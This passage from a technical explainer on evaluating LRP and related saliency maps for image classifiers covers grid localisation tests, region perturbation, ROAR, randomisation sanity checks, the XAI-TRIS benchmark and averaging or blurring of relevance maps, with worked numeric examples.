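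Some of these apparent failures may be correct. In one grid, two photographs showed different kinds of dog, and the features of one dog influenced the logit for the other. Relevance on the first dog lowered the localisation score, even though the network did use its features. This can happen even when the network classifies each photograph alone with high confidence, because a photograph can contain evidence for other classes in the grid while the right class still scores highest.

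### Cutting the connections

To remove this ambiguity, Rao and colleagues used the disconnected grids from their test of equivalent networks. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier, so when a map explains one classifier's output, any relevance on the other three photographs is certainly wrong.

They also placed two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. A method that responds to any object of the class marks both, although only one can affect the logit. GradCAM made this mistake because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole grid. Gradient×input and LRP were almost perfect, because the derivative with respect to an unconnected pixel is zero and LRP passes relevance only along connections.

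These networks are artificial, so Rao and colleagues also tried a milder version. The convolutional layers processed the whole grid, but each photograph still had its own classifier. Filters near a border could then take in a strip of the neighbouring photograph. The results hardly changed, apart from some relevance along the borders.

A perfect score on disconnected grids is weak evidence for a map. Gradient×input got one even though its positive relevance on ordinary grids was close to random. A map with all its relevance on the sky of the right photograph would also get one. Rao and colleagues therefore call a high score necessary but not sufficient. For the z+-rule, the result also depends on how the network is written, as in their example with two cancelling neurons.

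Neither kind of grid measures how a map divides relevance between the cat and the road it is on. The cat and the road are in the same photograph, so moving relevance from one to the other doesn't change the score.

### Why positive-only rules do well on grids

Rao and colleagues repeated the ordinary grid test with the γ-rule in the convolutional layers, keeping the ε-rule above them and the zB-rule in the first layer. They tried five values of γ and used the z+-rule as the limit of a very large γ. The middle column below gives the sum of the absolute relevance that a neuron with contributions of 10 and −9 passes on for each unit it receives, as a measure of how strongly each setting amplifies relevance.

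| γ | Absolute relevance passed on | Localisation on grids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | Poor |
| 0.001 | 18.8 | Poor |
| 0.01 | 17.4 | Poor |
| 0.1 | 10 | High |
| 0.25 | 6.1 | High |
| Very large (z+-rule) | 1 | High |

The pattern was the same for VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and the low values of γ did worst at the pixels. Such a small γ probably makes a difference because its effect compounds across layers. If each of the 15 convolutional layers after the first in VGG-19 amplified relevance like this neuron, raising γ from 0 to 0.01 would reduce the total amplification to about a quarter of its original value, and raising γ to 0.1 would reduce it to less than a ten-thousandth. Real neurons vary and their relevance partly cancels, so these figures only illustrate the trend.

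Rao and colleagues attribute the high scores to the signs of the relevance. The z+-rule never reverses a sign, so relevance that is positive at the last convolutional layer stays positive down to the pixels. A score that counts only positive values therefore mostly measures how well the relevance was localised at that layer. The ε-rule localises it well there, as does gradient×input.

For example, in a grid of two photographs, one neuron at the last convolutional layer might have a relevance of 8 in the right photograph, while two neurons at the same position in the wrong photograph have relevances of 5 and −5. Adding up the feature maps gives 8 in the right photograph and 0 in the wrong one, so the score is 1.

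Now suppose LRP-0 turns each unit of relevance into +10 on some pixels and −9 on others. The right photograph gets +80 and −72. The wrong one gets +50 and −45 from one neuron, and −50 and +45 from the other. If these values fall on different pixels, the positive relevance totals 80 in the right photograph and 95 in the wrong one, so the score is 0.46, about the chance level for two photographs.

Under the z+-rule, the two neurons tend to spread their relevance over the same pixels of the wrong photograph in similar proportions. The 5 and −5 then cancel, and the score stays close to 1. The same convergence that removes class information from z+ maps therefore raises the score here.

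A good grid score for a positive-only rule is therefore evidence about the top of the network, but it provides little evidence about the convolutional layers, whose negative contributions the map leaves out. Rao and colleagues regard better treatment of those contributions as an open problem.

Their result for ResNet-152 is harder to reconcile with what Sixt and colleagues found on ResNet-50, where nearly the same composite converged across the whole image. Input size may be part of the reason. A grid of 448 by 448 pixels gives the last layer of such a network 14 by 14 positions instead of 7 by 7, so relevance has further to spread before it reaches every photograph. One could check by mapping the same grid for two classes and comparing the maps inside a single photograph. If the fine pattern is the same for both, the map shows which photograph contains the evidence but not which details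 within it favour the class.

The sweep used the same γ in all convolutional layers, but some composites vary it. *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022) describes one that lowers γ from 0.5 near the pixels to 0.25, 0.1 and then 0 towards the output. This fits the explanation based on signs, because it limits amplification in the lower layers and keeps negative contributions in the upper ones. Pahde and colleagues' search on VGG-13 also favoured a high γ in the lowest layers.

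### Six rules on VGG-16

Gibaru and Nyiri compared six rules on VGG-16, applying each one throughout the network instead of combining rules in a composite. They explained the logit of the predicted class and treated max-pooling in the usual way.

The localisation scores come from 200 photographs of cats and dogs in the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which includes masks of the animals. Each score is the share of absolute relevance inside the mask, as in the 2022 benchmark CLEVR-XAI. The bias, negative relevance and faithfulness columns come from 200 photographs in Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. Faithfulness measures how the logit reacts when patches of the image are blurred, and higher values are better. The last column uses 50 more photographs. It gives the correlation between two rankings of their pixels by absolute relevance, one for the most likely class and one for the runner-up.

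| Rule | Logit left to biases | Negative relevance | Mass accuracy | Faithfulness | Correlation between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 50% | 0.736 | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| z+-rule | 16% | 0% | 0.816 | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | 32% | 20% | 0.855 | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| αβ-rule with weights that depend on activity | 10% | 0% | 0.785 | 0.419 | 1.00 |
| Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation | 9% | 0% | 0.642 | 0.329 | 1.00 |
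| Sinkhorn version with negative contributions | 40% | 2% | 0.820 | 0.427 | 1.00 |
| Random map | n/a | n/a | 0.577 | −0.001 | n/a |

The random map's 0.577 matches the animals' average share of the image, 58%. Given that share, a pixel on the animal has on average about 2 times the absolute relevance of a background pixel under LRP-0, 3 times under the z+-rule and 4 times under the αβ-rule. The plain Sinkhorn method, which tends to follow edges and textures, scores only slightly above the random map.

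LRP-0 is clearly better than chance at finding the animal but barely better than chance at ranking patches by their effect on the logit. Mass accuracy adds up absolute values, so a map that speckles the animal with alternating +10 and −10 scores high. The faithfulness test adds up signed relevance within each patch, so most of the speckle cancels.

The LRP-0 result also seems to conflict with the grid test, in which gradient×input was close to random. The type of image probably matters, because a photograph of one pet usually has more texture on the animal than behind it, and speckle is strongest where many filters respond. In a grid, all four photographs contain a textured object, so marking texture no longer improves the score. A score on photographs with a single object may thus reward any method that marks the most detailed part of the picture.

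The αβ-rule puts more relevance on the animal than the z+-rule does (0.855 against 0.816), but its maps are no better at predicting which patches the logit depends on. Gibaru and Nyiri compared the two rules' faithfulness scores photograph by photograph and found no clear difference.

The last column shows the biggest gap in the localisation score, which doesn't measure whether a map is specific to its class. Under the z+-rule, the pixel rankings for the two classes are practically identical, so a map started from the runner-up class would have had about the same mass accuracy. Some similarity is expected when the runner-up is a related class, but LRP-0 gives a correlation of 0.76 on the same network and photographs, so the classes don't depend on the pixels in exactly the same way. The correlation also ignores signs, so under the αβ-rule it could be 1.00 even if some regions are positive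 in one map and negative in the other.

Dividing the object into parts gives more information than a single score. In a separate analysis, Gibaru and Nyiri used the pet photographs to divide relevance among the head, the body and the background. They kept 200 of the 581 photographs they examined, leaving out many because the crop had cut off part of the head or because the head or body was too small. The medians for the z+-rule were:

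| Region | Share of the image | Share of the logit |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 21% | 42% |
| Body | 26% | 22% |
| Background | 49% | 18% |
| Biases | none | 17% |

The head received 2.5 times as much relevance per unit of area as the body, and had the higher value in 198 of the 200 photographs. This is more specific than a high score for the whole animal, and edges or texture alone are less likely to produce it. But the selection favours clear portraits, so the figures may not hold for small or partly hidden animals.

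The z+-rule could have leaked the 18% onto the background, or the network could be using grass and sofas to recognise pets. A mask score counts it as an error in both cases. Gibaru and Nyiri note that these shares describe how their rule distributes relevance and are not a causal test of the units that carry it.

### Using the scores on a suspicious map

Someone with a doubtful map of a cat on a road can put that photograph into a grid with three others that the same network classifies confidently. Comparing the mask score with the grid scores narrows down the cause:

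| Result | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Low with a mask, high on ordinary grids | The network uses the surroundings, or the rule tints the background near the object | Replace the road and compute the logit |
| Low on ordinary grids, high on disconnected ones | Speckle, or features that several photographs share | Swap the photograph that wrongly holds relevance for another and compute the logit |
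| Low on disconnected grids | An error in the code, or a rule that passes relevance to neurons whose effects cancel | Compare with gradient×input, which should put no relevance on unconnected photographs |
| High with a mask, but the same for an unrelated class | The rule has lost the class | Put both classes into one grid and explain each |

Interpreting the second row requires care with the chance level. If half of the map's positive relevance is in the cat's photograph and the rest is spread evenly over the other three, speckle is the more likely explanation for the relevance outside the cat's photograph. If nearly all the rest is in one photograph of a fox, the network may be responding to the fur. If so, replacing the fox with a teapot should lower the logit for "cat".

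A localisation score is most informative when the mask marks something the network is known to use. Delzer and Bender's watermarked portraits come close to meeting this condition, because their classifier relied heavily on the watermark. If the watermark in the corner covers 4% of the image, the chance score is 0.04, so a score of 0.5 is strong evidence that the map finds this shortcut. The same map would look poor if the mask marked the face, where most people would expect the relevance to be.

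## Testing whether the marked pixels matter to the model

For most photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels the network uses, so there is no mask to compare the map with. The earlier check didn't need a mask either, since it only replaced a suspicious region and compared the logits. Region perturbation applies that check to every patch of an image and then to a whole dataset.

### Region perturbation on four patches

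To test a map, one divides the image into patches and adds up the relevance in each. One then replaces the patch with the highest total, runs the network and records the score of the explained class. This is repeated with the next most relevant patch, keeping the earlier replacements, until no patches are left. If the map is good, the score falls quickly. Replacing the least relevant patches first should instead keep the score high for as long as possible.

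Suppose a model gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 10, and the photograph is divided into four patches: head, body, road and sky. Replacing these patches lowers the logit by 5, 3, 2 and 0 respectively, whatever order they are replaced in. One map ranks the patches correctly. A second map assigns too much relevance to the road and ranks them road, head, body, sky.

| Map and order | Logit after replacing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 patches | Mean |
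|---|---|---|
| First map, most relevant first | 10, 5, 2, 0, 0 | 3.4 |
| First map, least relevant first | 10, 10, 8, 5, 0 | 6.6 |
| Second map, most relevant first | 10, 8, 3, 0, 0 | 4.2 |
| Second map, least relevant first | 10, 10, 7, 2, 0 | 5.8 |

The difference between the two means is 3.2 for the first map and 1.6 for the second. A random ranking gives a difference of 0 on average, and reversing the correct ranking gives −3.2. The individual steps show where the second map goes wrong. Replacing its top patch lowers the logit by only 2, while replacing the next one lowers it by 5.

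Like rank accuracy, region perturbation uses only the order of the patches, so it can't detect a background tint weaker than the relevance on the object. A map that gave the patches 5, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 would still get the full 3.2. The result also depends on the fill, as it does when checking a single region.

### The early result in favour of LRP

In 2015, Samek and colleagues used region perturbation to compare LRP with two older methods. Sensitivity maps show the size of each pixel's derivative. Deconvolution passes a signal back through the network's weights and drops its negative part at every ReLU. The researchers replaced patches in one order only, most relevant first, and measured the area over the curve:

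AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · ⟨ Σ_{k=0}^{L} (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) ⟩

Here f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) is the score after k replacements, L is the total number of replacements, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A higher value is better. For the first map in the example, the value is 10 − 3.4 = 6.6.

The researchers tested 5,040 images from each of three datasets: ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, and SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes. They filled patches of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours, on the grounds that a region is highly relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the model's score. They stopped after 100 patches, which covered 15.7% of the image.

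LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets, and deconvolution came second. On SUN397, the sensitivity maps did worse than a random order. The lead over a random order was much smaller on the two scene datasets than on ImageNet. Samek and colleagues attribute this difference to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere.

This is good evidence that LRP finds important regions better than the size of the derivative does. But several of the researchers had developed LRP, and the comparison did not include gradient×input, the method that LRP-0 reduces to in a ReLU network. The test also stopped after 100 patches, so it didn't measure how well the maps ranked the other 84% of the image, where much of a faint background tint would lie.

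AOPC also rose with accuracy as a network learned to classify CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. A low AOPC may therefore result from a poorly trained network or a poor propagation rule, so comparing rules on the same network is safer.

### Why cancelling signs lower the score

Gibaru and Nyiri replaced patches of 16 by 16 pixels with blurred copies, in both orders, and took the difference between the areas under the two curves. This difference is the faithfulness score from the earlier comparison on VGG-16. The z+-rule scored 0.431 and LRP-0 only 0.053, because LRP-0's positive and negative values largely cancel within a patch.

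The grainy wall from earlier, with LRP-0 relevance of −10, 11, −10, 11, −10 and 11, shows how this ruins the ranking. If we divide the row into two patches of three pixels, their totals are −9 and 12, so the first patch appears to count strongly against the class and the second strongly for it.

Replacing either patch with its average brightness lowers the logit from 3 to 1.67, and replacing both lowers it to 0.33. The two patches matter equally, so the curve is the same whichever is replaced first, and the difference between the areas is 0. The totals of −9 and 12 come from the one pixel in each patch that is left over when positive and negative pixels are paired. Moving the border between the patches by one pixel would give totals of 1 and 2, or 2 and 1.

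The low score is fair for judging whether the map shows which regions matter, because the patch totals are misleading. The score doesn't show that the LRP-0 values are wrong as derivatives multiplied by pixel values. Ranking patches by absolute relevance would avoid the cancellation, but it would favour textured patches even if their contributions had no net effect.

The gap between the two rules doesn't appear in every network. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, Gibaru and Nyiri measured 0.216 for both LRP-0 and a version of the z+-rule that conserves relevance at neurons without positive contributions. LRP-0 is no longer equivalent to gradient×input on this network, and gradient×input scored 0.063. The best rule, whose weights depend on each neuron's activity, scored 0.249.

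They also kept only the most relevant 10% of the pixels and blurred the rest of the image. ConvNeXt-Tiny still recognised 47% of the photographs with the activity-based rule and 41% with the modified z+-rule. The activity-based rule did better in both tests, although neither gap is large.

Like the localisation score, this score doesn't show that a map is specific to its class. A z+ map for the runner-up class would probably have scored about 0.431 on VGG-16 too. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that such tests favour maps that cover the object.

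### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) examined how much unnatural images distort such tests. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar images rather than from missing information.

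The ROAR (remove and retrain) test ranks the pixels of every training and test image by their estimated importance and replaces the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. It then trains five networks from scratch for each setting and measures their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better ranking.

Hooker and colleagues first tried ROAR on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only four were informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain the model, which made the ranking look good. When they did retrain it, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones remained.

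On ImageNet and two other photograph datasets, plain derivatives, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking or a Sobel filter, which marks edges without using the network. Hooker and colleagues did not test LRP. Integrated gradients is closely related to gradient×input, so the result is a reason for caution about LRP-0, but we can infer little from it about composites.

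ROAR also measures something different from faithfulness. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag, a faithful map marks the tag, so ROAR removes the tag from every photograph. The new network then learns to recognise the horse itself, accuracy hardly drops, and the map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant source of the same information is gone, so they measure it at several levels of removal.

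The shape of the removed area can distort the result too. If a map marks the whole cat, the altered photograph contains a grey cat-shaped hole, and a new network can learn to recognise the hole.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a map without using the model or the data can often improve its ROAR score. Such processing can't add information about the model, so a better score doesn't prove that a map is more informative. They trace the problem to a bias toward blurry masks, which they also observed in ROAD, a variant of the test. If a z+ map beat an LRP-0 map under ROAR, the z+ map's smoothness alone might explain the difference. One could check this by blurring the LRP-0 map to the same degree and repeating the test.

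### Masks from a different network

In *Validation and generalization of pixel-wise relevance in convolutional neural networks*, Crawford, Margalit and colleagues (2020) show that a map can pass a removal test without being specific to the network it came from. They took VGG-16 networks trained on either ImageNet or photographs of faces and retrained the last layer to recognise a person's identity or gender, giving 20 networks, five for each combination. When they masked the pixels with the highest absolute relevance under a composite of LRP rules, accuracy fell towards chance.

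Masks from another network with the same original training but different random initial weights in the last layer lowered accuracy about as much. So did masks from a network retrained for the other task. Masks from networks with different original training had a weaker effect in three of the four groups.

Networks with the same original training had identical convolutional layers, so similar maps are expected. The removal test confirmed that the marked pixels were important, but it couldn't show that the maps depended on whether the network was identifying a person or their gender. With only five networks per combination, the comparison could also have missed a small difference.

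When pixels were masked in order of absolute relevance, the ImageNet networks retrained on gender became slightly more accurate as the mask reached 31.6% of the pixels. Crawford and colleagues explain that the mask had removed positive and negative relevance unevenly. It is therefore better to remove the positive pixels first and test the negative ones separately, since removing negative pixels should raise the score.

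### Randomising the weights

A more direct way to test whether a map depends on what the network has learned is to replace the trained weights with random ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this starting at the top layer and working down. After each step, they made a new map and compared it with the original. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on the weights that were replaced.

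LRP does badly on the top-down randomization test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues ran it on networks including ResNet-50. Maps from LRP and guided backpropagation stayed more similar to the originals than maps from derivatives, gradient×input or integrated gradients did. But when the researchers blurred the 30 patches of each image that a method marked as most relevant, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the other three methods.

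Binder and colleagues, some of whom developed LRP, explain the discrepancy by two faults in the randomisation test. One is the measure of similarity, SSIM, which compares two maps A and B in small windows:

SSIM = (2μ_Aμ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a map's mean in the window, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the maps are unrelated noise, each with a variance of 1, their covariance is about 0, and with C₂ = 0.01 the second factor is 0.01/2.01, or about 0.005. If they share a pattern that gives a covariance of 0.5, the factor is 1.01/2.01, or about 0.5. Pure noise therefore gets an almost perfect score for changing, though it contains no information about the network. Methods with noisy maps, such as gradient×input, benefit from the same effect.

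The other fault is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map leaves the lake blank both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 in VGG-16, the LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and left the grass and water mostly blank.

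Strongly active neurons also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomized. Suppose a neuron with random weights has two groups with the same number of inputs, and every input in one group is at least ten times as large as any input in the other. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger contribution to a positive total.

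Skip connections preserve even more of the signal. Randomising one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34 left its logits clearly correlated with the original ones, because much of the signal bypassed that layer. The LRP map also barely changed, and a map that changed completely would have been wrong. When Binder and colleagues separated the two routes, only the relevance that passed through the random layer had changed.

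### What the dispute is about

Both sides agree that a map should change if the network's behaviour changes. Adebayo and colleagues proposed discarding methods whose maps stay similar after the network's weights are randomised. Sixt and colleagues proposed the same, and proved that the z+-rule loses class information over many layers. Binder and colleagues accept the test only as a pass or fail check for whether randomising has any effect on the map, and not as a way to rank the methods that pass.

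They are right about the ranking, because a method can improve its score just by adding noise. Their arguments still don't justify the z+-rule. They explain why the lake stays blank and the most active regions remain visible, but not why maps for two different classes should have the same fine pattern in a network whose weights are intact. Sixt and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on SSIM or on randomising anything. The VGG-16 example used a composite with LRP-0 in the upper layers and a γ that varied by layer, so it doesn't show what happens when the z+-rule is used throughout.

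The good results with blurred patches don't prove that the marked pixels matter to the model either, because the shared masks in Crawford and colleagues' experiment also worked on networks with a different last layer.

A fairer version of the test compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. If randomising the last layer changes the logit for "cat" from 10 to −2 and the map stays the same apart from its scale, the map doesn't explain that logit. If the logit stays near 10, we should expect a similar map. The comparison should keep the signs of the map's values, since Binder and colleagues cite earlier work in which integrated gradients failed the test on absolute values but passed it on signed ones. They also suggest leaving out pixels that the lower layers don't respond to and relevance that passes through skip connections. They concede that these changes are hard to define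 for every kind of network.

### Images with known class pixels

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark from the PatternLocal experiments, avoids both removal and randomisation because its informative pixels are known. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, placed shapes made of four blocks, a T and an L, on noisy backgrounds of 64 by 64 pixels. They designed four tasks:

| Task | What determines the class |
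|---|---|
| Linear | A T near the top left or an L near the bottom right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes, but they scale the background's values instead of adding to them |
| Moving shapes | A T or an L at a random position and rotation |
| XOR | Both shapes are present, and the class depends on whether they have the same sign |

Each task had three types of background: independent noise at every pixel, smoothed noise, and ImageNet photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, which turns background pixels near the shape into suppressors. Clark and colleagues trained a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network, and tested 16 explanation methods, including LRP. Among other things, they measured the share of absolute relevance that fell on the informative pixels.

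Smoothed background noise made the explanations worse in most cases. On the moving-shape and XOR tasks with this background, a Laplace filter, which detects edges without using the model, beat nearly all the methods. Clark and colleagues don't name LRP as an exception, and they found no method that was best throughout. PatternAttribution worked well on the linear and XOR tasks but generally less well on the others.

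LRP did poorly at finding the class pixels in this test, but the result has limits. Clark and colleagues mostly used the software's default settings, so it may not apply to a composite chosen for the network. Taking absolute values also counts speckle in full. The edge filter has an advantage on smoothed noise because the shape has much sharper edges than anything around it.

The bigger objection is that a model may not use the pixels that the benchmark marks as correct. In the linear task, a missing T is as informative as a visible L, so a model could use only the top left corner. Clark and colleagues say that an explanation marking only this corner would be equally correct. The share of relevance on informative pixels doesn't penalise such a map, but it does penalise a faithful map of a model that uses the background to cancel noise. The map in the earlier two-pixel example, with −1 on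 the informative pixel and +2 on the suppressor, would score 1/3.

Clark and colleagues reply that measures of faithfulness can themselves give suppressors high importance. Their benchmark fairly tests maps that people read as showing where the class is visible, but it can't show whether LRP describes a model correctly unless one also checks which pixels the model uses. For example, they found that networks with similar accuracy produced very different maps. They see this as a risk of misinterpretation, but the networks may have used different pixels.

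### A sequence of tests for one model

The following tests suit a single network and its own dataset. They need the same propagation rules throughout and a few hundred images, because results vary from one image to another.

1. Run region perturbation in both orders, with at least two fills, and do the same for a random ranking and an edge filter. Trust the map less if it doesn't clearly beat both, or if its lead disappears with another fill.
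2. Shift the patch grid by half a patch and repeat the test. If the ranking of regions changes a lot, the patch totals depend on where opposing values happen to cancel, and the map is unreliable at that scale.
3. Find the background patches that rank near the top and replace each of them alone. If the logit hardly moves under any fill, even with the object's patches replaced as well, the relevance there is probably false.
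4. Rank the patches by the map for an unrelated class, but follow the logit of the original class. If the curve falls just as fast, the map may show where the main object is, but it doesn't show what supports this class in particular.
5. Randomise the last layer, then all layers, and compare the signed maps along with the logits. A map that keeps its fine pattern while the logits change completely reflects the image more than the trained network.
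6. Add an artificial cue to the training images of one class, such as a small watermark, and train a copy of the network on them. First confirm that removing the cue lowers the logit. If it does and the map still gives the cue little relevance, the same rules could miss a real shortcut in the original network.

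## Averaging, blurring and reading the map at a coarser scale

A map can be too noisy to read pixel by pixel and still correctly show which larger areas are relevant. People therefore average maps over altered copies of the image, blur them, or stop the backward pass before it reaches the pixels. Each of these makes speckle less visible, but most of the improvement comes from using the map to identify relevant areas, which is easier than identifying relevant pixels.

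### Averaging over noisy copies

*SmoothGrad* (2017) introduced the method of averaging the derivative maps from many copies of an image, each with random noise added. It conjectures that noisy derivatives and noisy maps are linked. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still treats it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or a limitation of the method.

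Raulf, Däubener and colleagues, in *SmoothLRP* (2021), applied the same averaging to LRP:

R̄_i = (1/m) Σ_k R_i(x + n_k)

Here x is the image, each n_k is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise, and m is the number of copies. Raulf and colleagues used 50 copies and a standard deviation of 0.05. On VGG-16 and a photograph of a castle, they saw minor improvements under LRP-0, the ε-rule, the γ-rule and a composite. With the composite, averaging reduced the background noise in the maps for almost all of 300 ImageNet photographs. Six people then chose the better explanation for a number of images and tended to prefer the ordinary map where it showed more edges and detail. These results are evidence about how the maps look, and Raulf and colleagues call them preliminary.

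The grainy wall from earlier, with its six pixels of 10 and 11 in turn, shows what averaging does to the numbers. With infinitely many noisy copies, LRP-0 gives:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Averaged relevance of the six pixels | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10, 11, −10, 11, −10, 11 | 3 |
| 1 | −7.4, 6.2, −4.8, 6.2, −4.8, 8.6 | 4.0 |
| 5 | −4.2, 4.0, 1.7, 4.0, 1.7, 7.5 | 14.7 |

The signs alternate less as the noise grows, because different neurons are active in different copies. But the averaged map's total relevance also grows, because it equals the average logit of the noisy copies. The strongest noise raises that average from 3 to 14.7 by adding edges that the wall doesn't have.

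Averaging maps over slightly noisy copies of an image corrects an error. An invisible change in the image can switch a ReLU or change which input is the largest in a pooling window, making the map jump. This jump is specific to that exact image, so averaging removes it. With stronger noise, the average instead describes what the network does with noisy images. Comparing the average logit of the copies with the original logit is a quick way to tell which case applies.

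Averaging does not remove errors that are the same in every map. If the z+-rule wrongly assigns relevance to the road in each map, the average will too. Averaging also doesn't fix errors caused by a poor baseline, a skip connection that the code handles wrongly, or a rule that gives every class the same map.

### How many copies each rule needs

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, derived limits on how far an average over m copies can be from the average over infinitely many. Suppose the total relevance is scaled to 1 and a pixel's relevance always stays within a range of width w. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, the error is below t with probability at least 1 − δ if

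m ≥ w² · ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies under any rule. The rules differ in w. In a network with n layers, the αβ-rule has

w = 2ⁿ⁻¹ · (1 + 2β) · (1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

if β is positive, and w = 1 if β is zero, which is the z+-rule. For the γ-rule with γ of at least 4,

w = (2b)ⁿ⁻¹ · (b + 1/(√γ − 1)), with b = (1 + γ)/(1 + γ − √γ)

This second bound holds only if the negative contributions to each neuron add up to less than √γ times the positive ones. Because the proofs limit the sum of all positive values and the sum of all negative ones, the same w also applies to the total over a region such as a road. For 16 layers, an error of at most 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the formulas give:

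| Rule | Width of the range, w | Copies that guarantee the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| z+-rule | 1 | 185 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1,000 | 56,000 | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| γ-rule, γ = 100 | 190,000 | 7 × 10¹² |
| αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | 3.2 billion | 2 × 10²¹ |
| LRP-0 and ε-rule | Depends on the network's weights | No general number |

Only the first of these numbers is useful in practice. The others describe a worst case that real networks probably never approach. For instance, the γ-rule turns into the z+-rule as γ grows without limit, but its bound falls only to 32,768, not to 1. The usual γ of 0.25 is too small for the bound to apply.

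Binder and colleagues therefore also measured how quickly the averages settle. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they made two separate sets of noisy copies, averaged the maps in each set, and computed the distance between the two averages. They used 25, 50 and 100 copies, since several hundred would make the method too slow for most uses. The table shows how many times larger the distance was for gradient×input than for each LRP rule, with 100 copies and all averages scaled to the same length:

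| Network | z+-rule | αβ-rule, α = 2 and β = 1 | γ = 1,000 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 8.7 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 8.0 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If the distance shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, a ratio of 8 means that gradient×input needs about 64 times as many copies as the z+-rule. On Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, the γ-rule settled more slowly than gradient×input. When the copies differed in brightness, contrast and colour instead of noise, the αβ-rule lost most of its advantage on the two convolutional networks. Without the scaling, the ratios ran from about 50 to tens of thousands, but much of that comes from the different sizes of the values.

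A rule that settles quickly isn't necessarily faithful. The z+-rule needs few copies because its fractions are never negative and always add up to 1, whatever the weights. Binder and colleagues use the same property to explain why LRP maps change so little when someone randomises the weights.

For a single suspicious map, repeating their measurement is easier than using the bounds. One can make 50 noisy copies of the image, average the first 25 maps and the last 25 separately, and compare the road's share of the relevance in the two averages. If the shares are 0.20 and 0.21, there are enough copies for that region. If they are 0.05 and 0.30, the average is still mostly noise.

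### Blurring the signed values

Blurring replaces each pixel's relevance with a weighted average over its neighbourhood. It needs only one map, and it works on speckle because opposite signs cancel. Here is a patch of 4 by 4 pixels from a speckled map:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 9 | −8 | 7 | −6 | 2 |
| Row 2 | −7 | 8 | −9 | 8 | 0 |
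| Row 3 | 6 | −5 | 8 | −9 | 0 |
| Row 4 | −8 | 9 | −7 | 6 | 0 |

The positive values add up to 61 and the negative ones to −59, so the patch has a net relevance of 2, or 0.125 per pixel. A plot of the raw map shows strong red and blue where there is almost no net evidence. Dividing the patch into quarters gives totals of 2, 0, 2 and −2, so the sign still varies between quarters.

The blur has to come before any step that removes signs. If a script first sets the negative values to zero, the same patch averages 3.8 per pixel and turns into a solid red area.

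Rao and colleagues blurred maps from gradient×input and integrated gradients with a Gaussian kernel, which gives nearby pixels the most weight. A kernel K pixels wide had a standard deviation of K/4. On VGG-19, both methods' scores in the grid test rose with kernel size. With K = 257, integrated gradients at the pixels scored higher than GradCAM at the last convolutional layer. Since VGG-19 has only ReLU and max-pooling layers besides its linear ones, the result for gradient×input also holds for LRP-0.

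On ResNets, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient×input. Rao and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation, which scrambles the signs of contributions, was the cause. They repeated the test on a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, and gradient×input again showed no systematic gain. Merging the normalisation into the convolutions wouldn't help, because it leaves gradient×input unchanged.

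They also checked whether the blurred maps succeed and fail on the same grids as GradCAM, using the rank correlation between the two methods' scores:

| Method at the pixels | Network | Without blur | With the best kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | VGG-19 | 0.30 | 0.78 (K = 129) |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet-152 | 0.16 | 0.48 (K = 129) |
| Gradient×input | VGG-19 | 0.20 | 0.44 (K = 65) |
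| Gradient×input | ResNet-152 | 0.10 | 0.18 (K = 65) |

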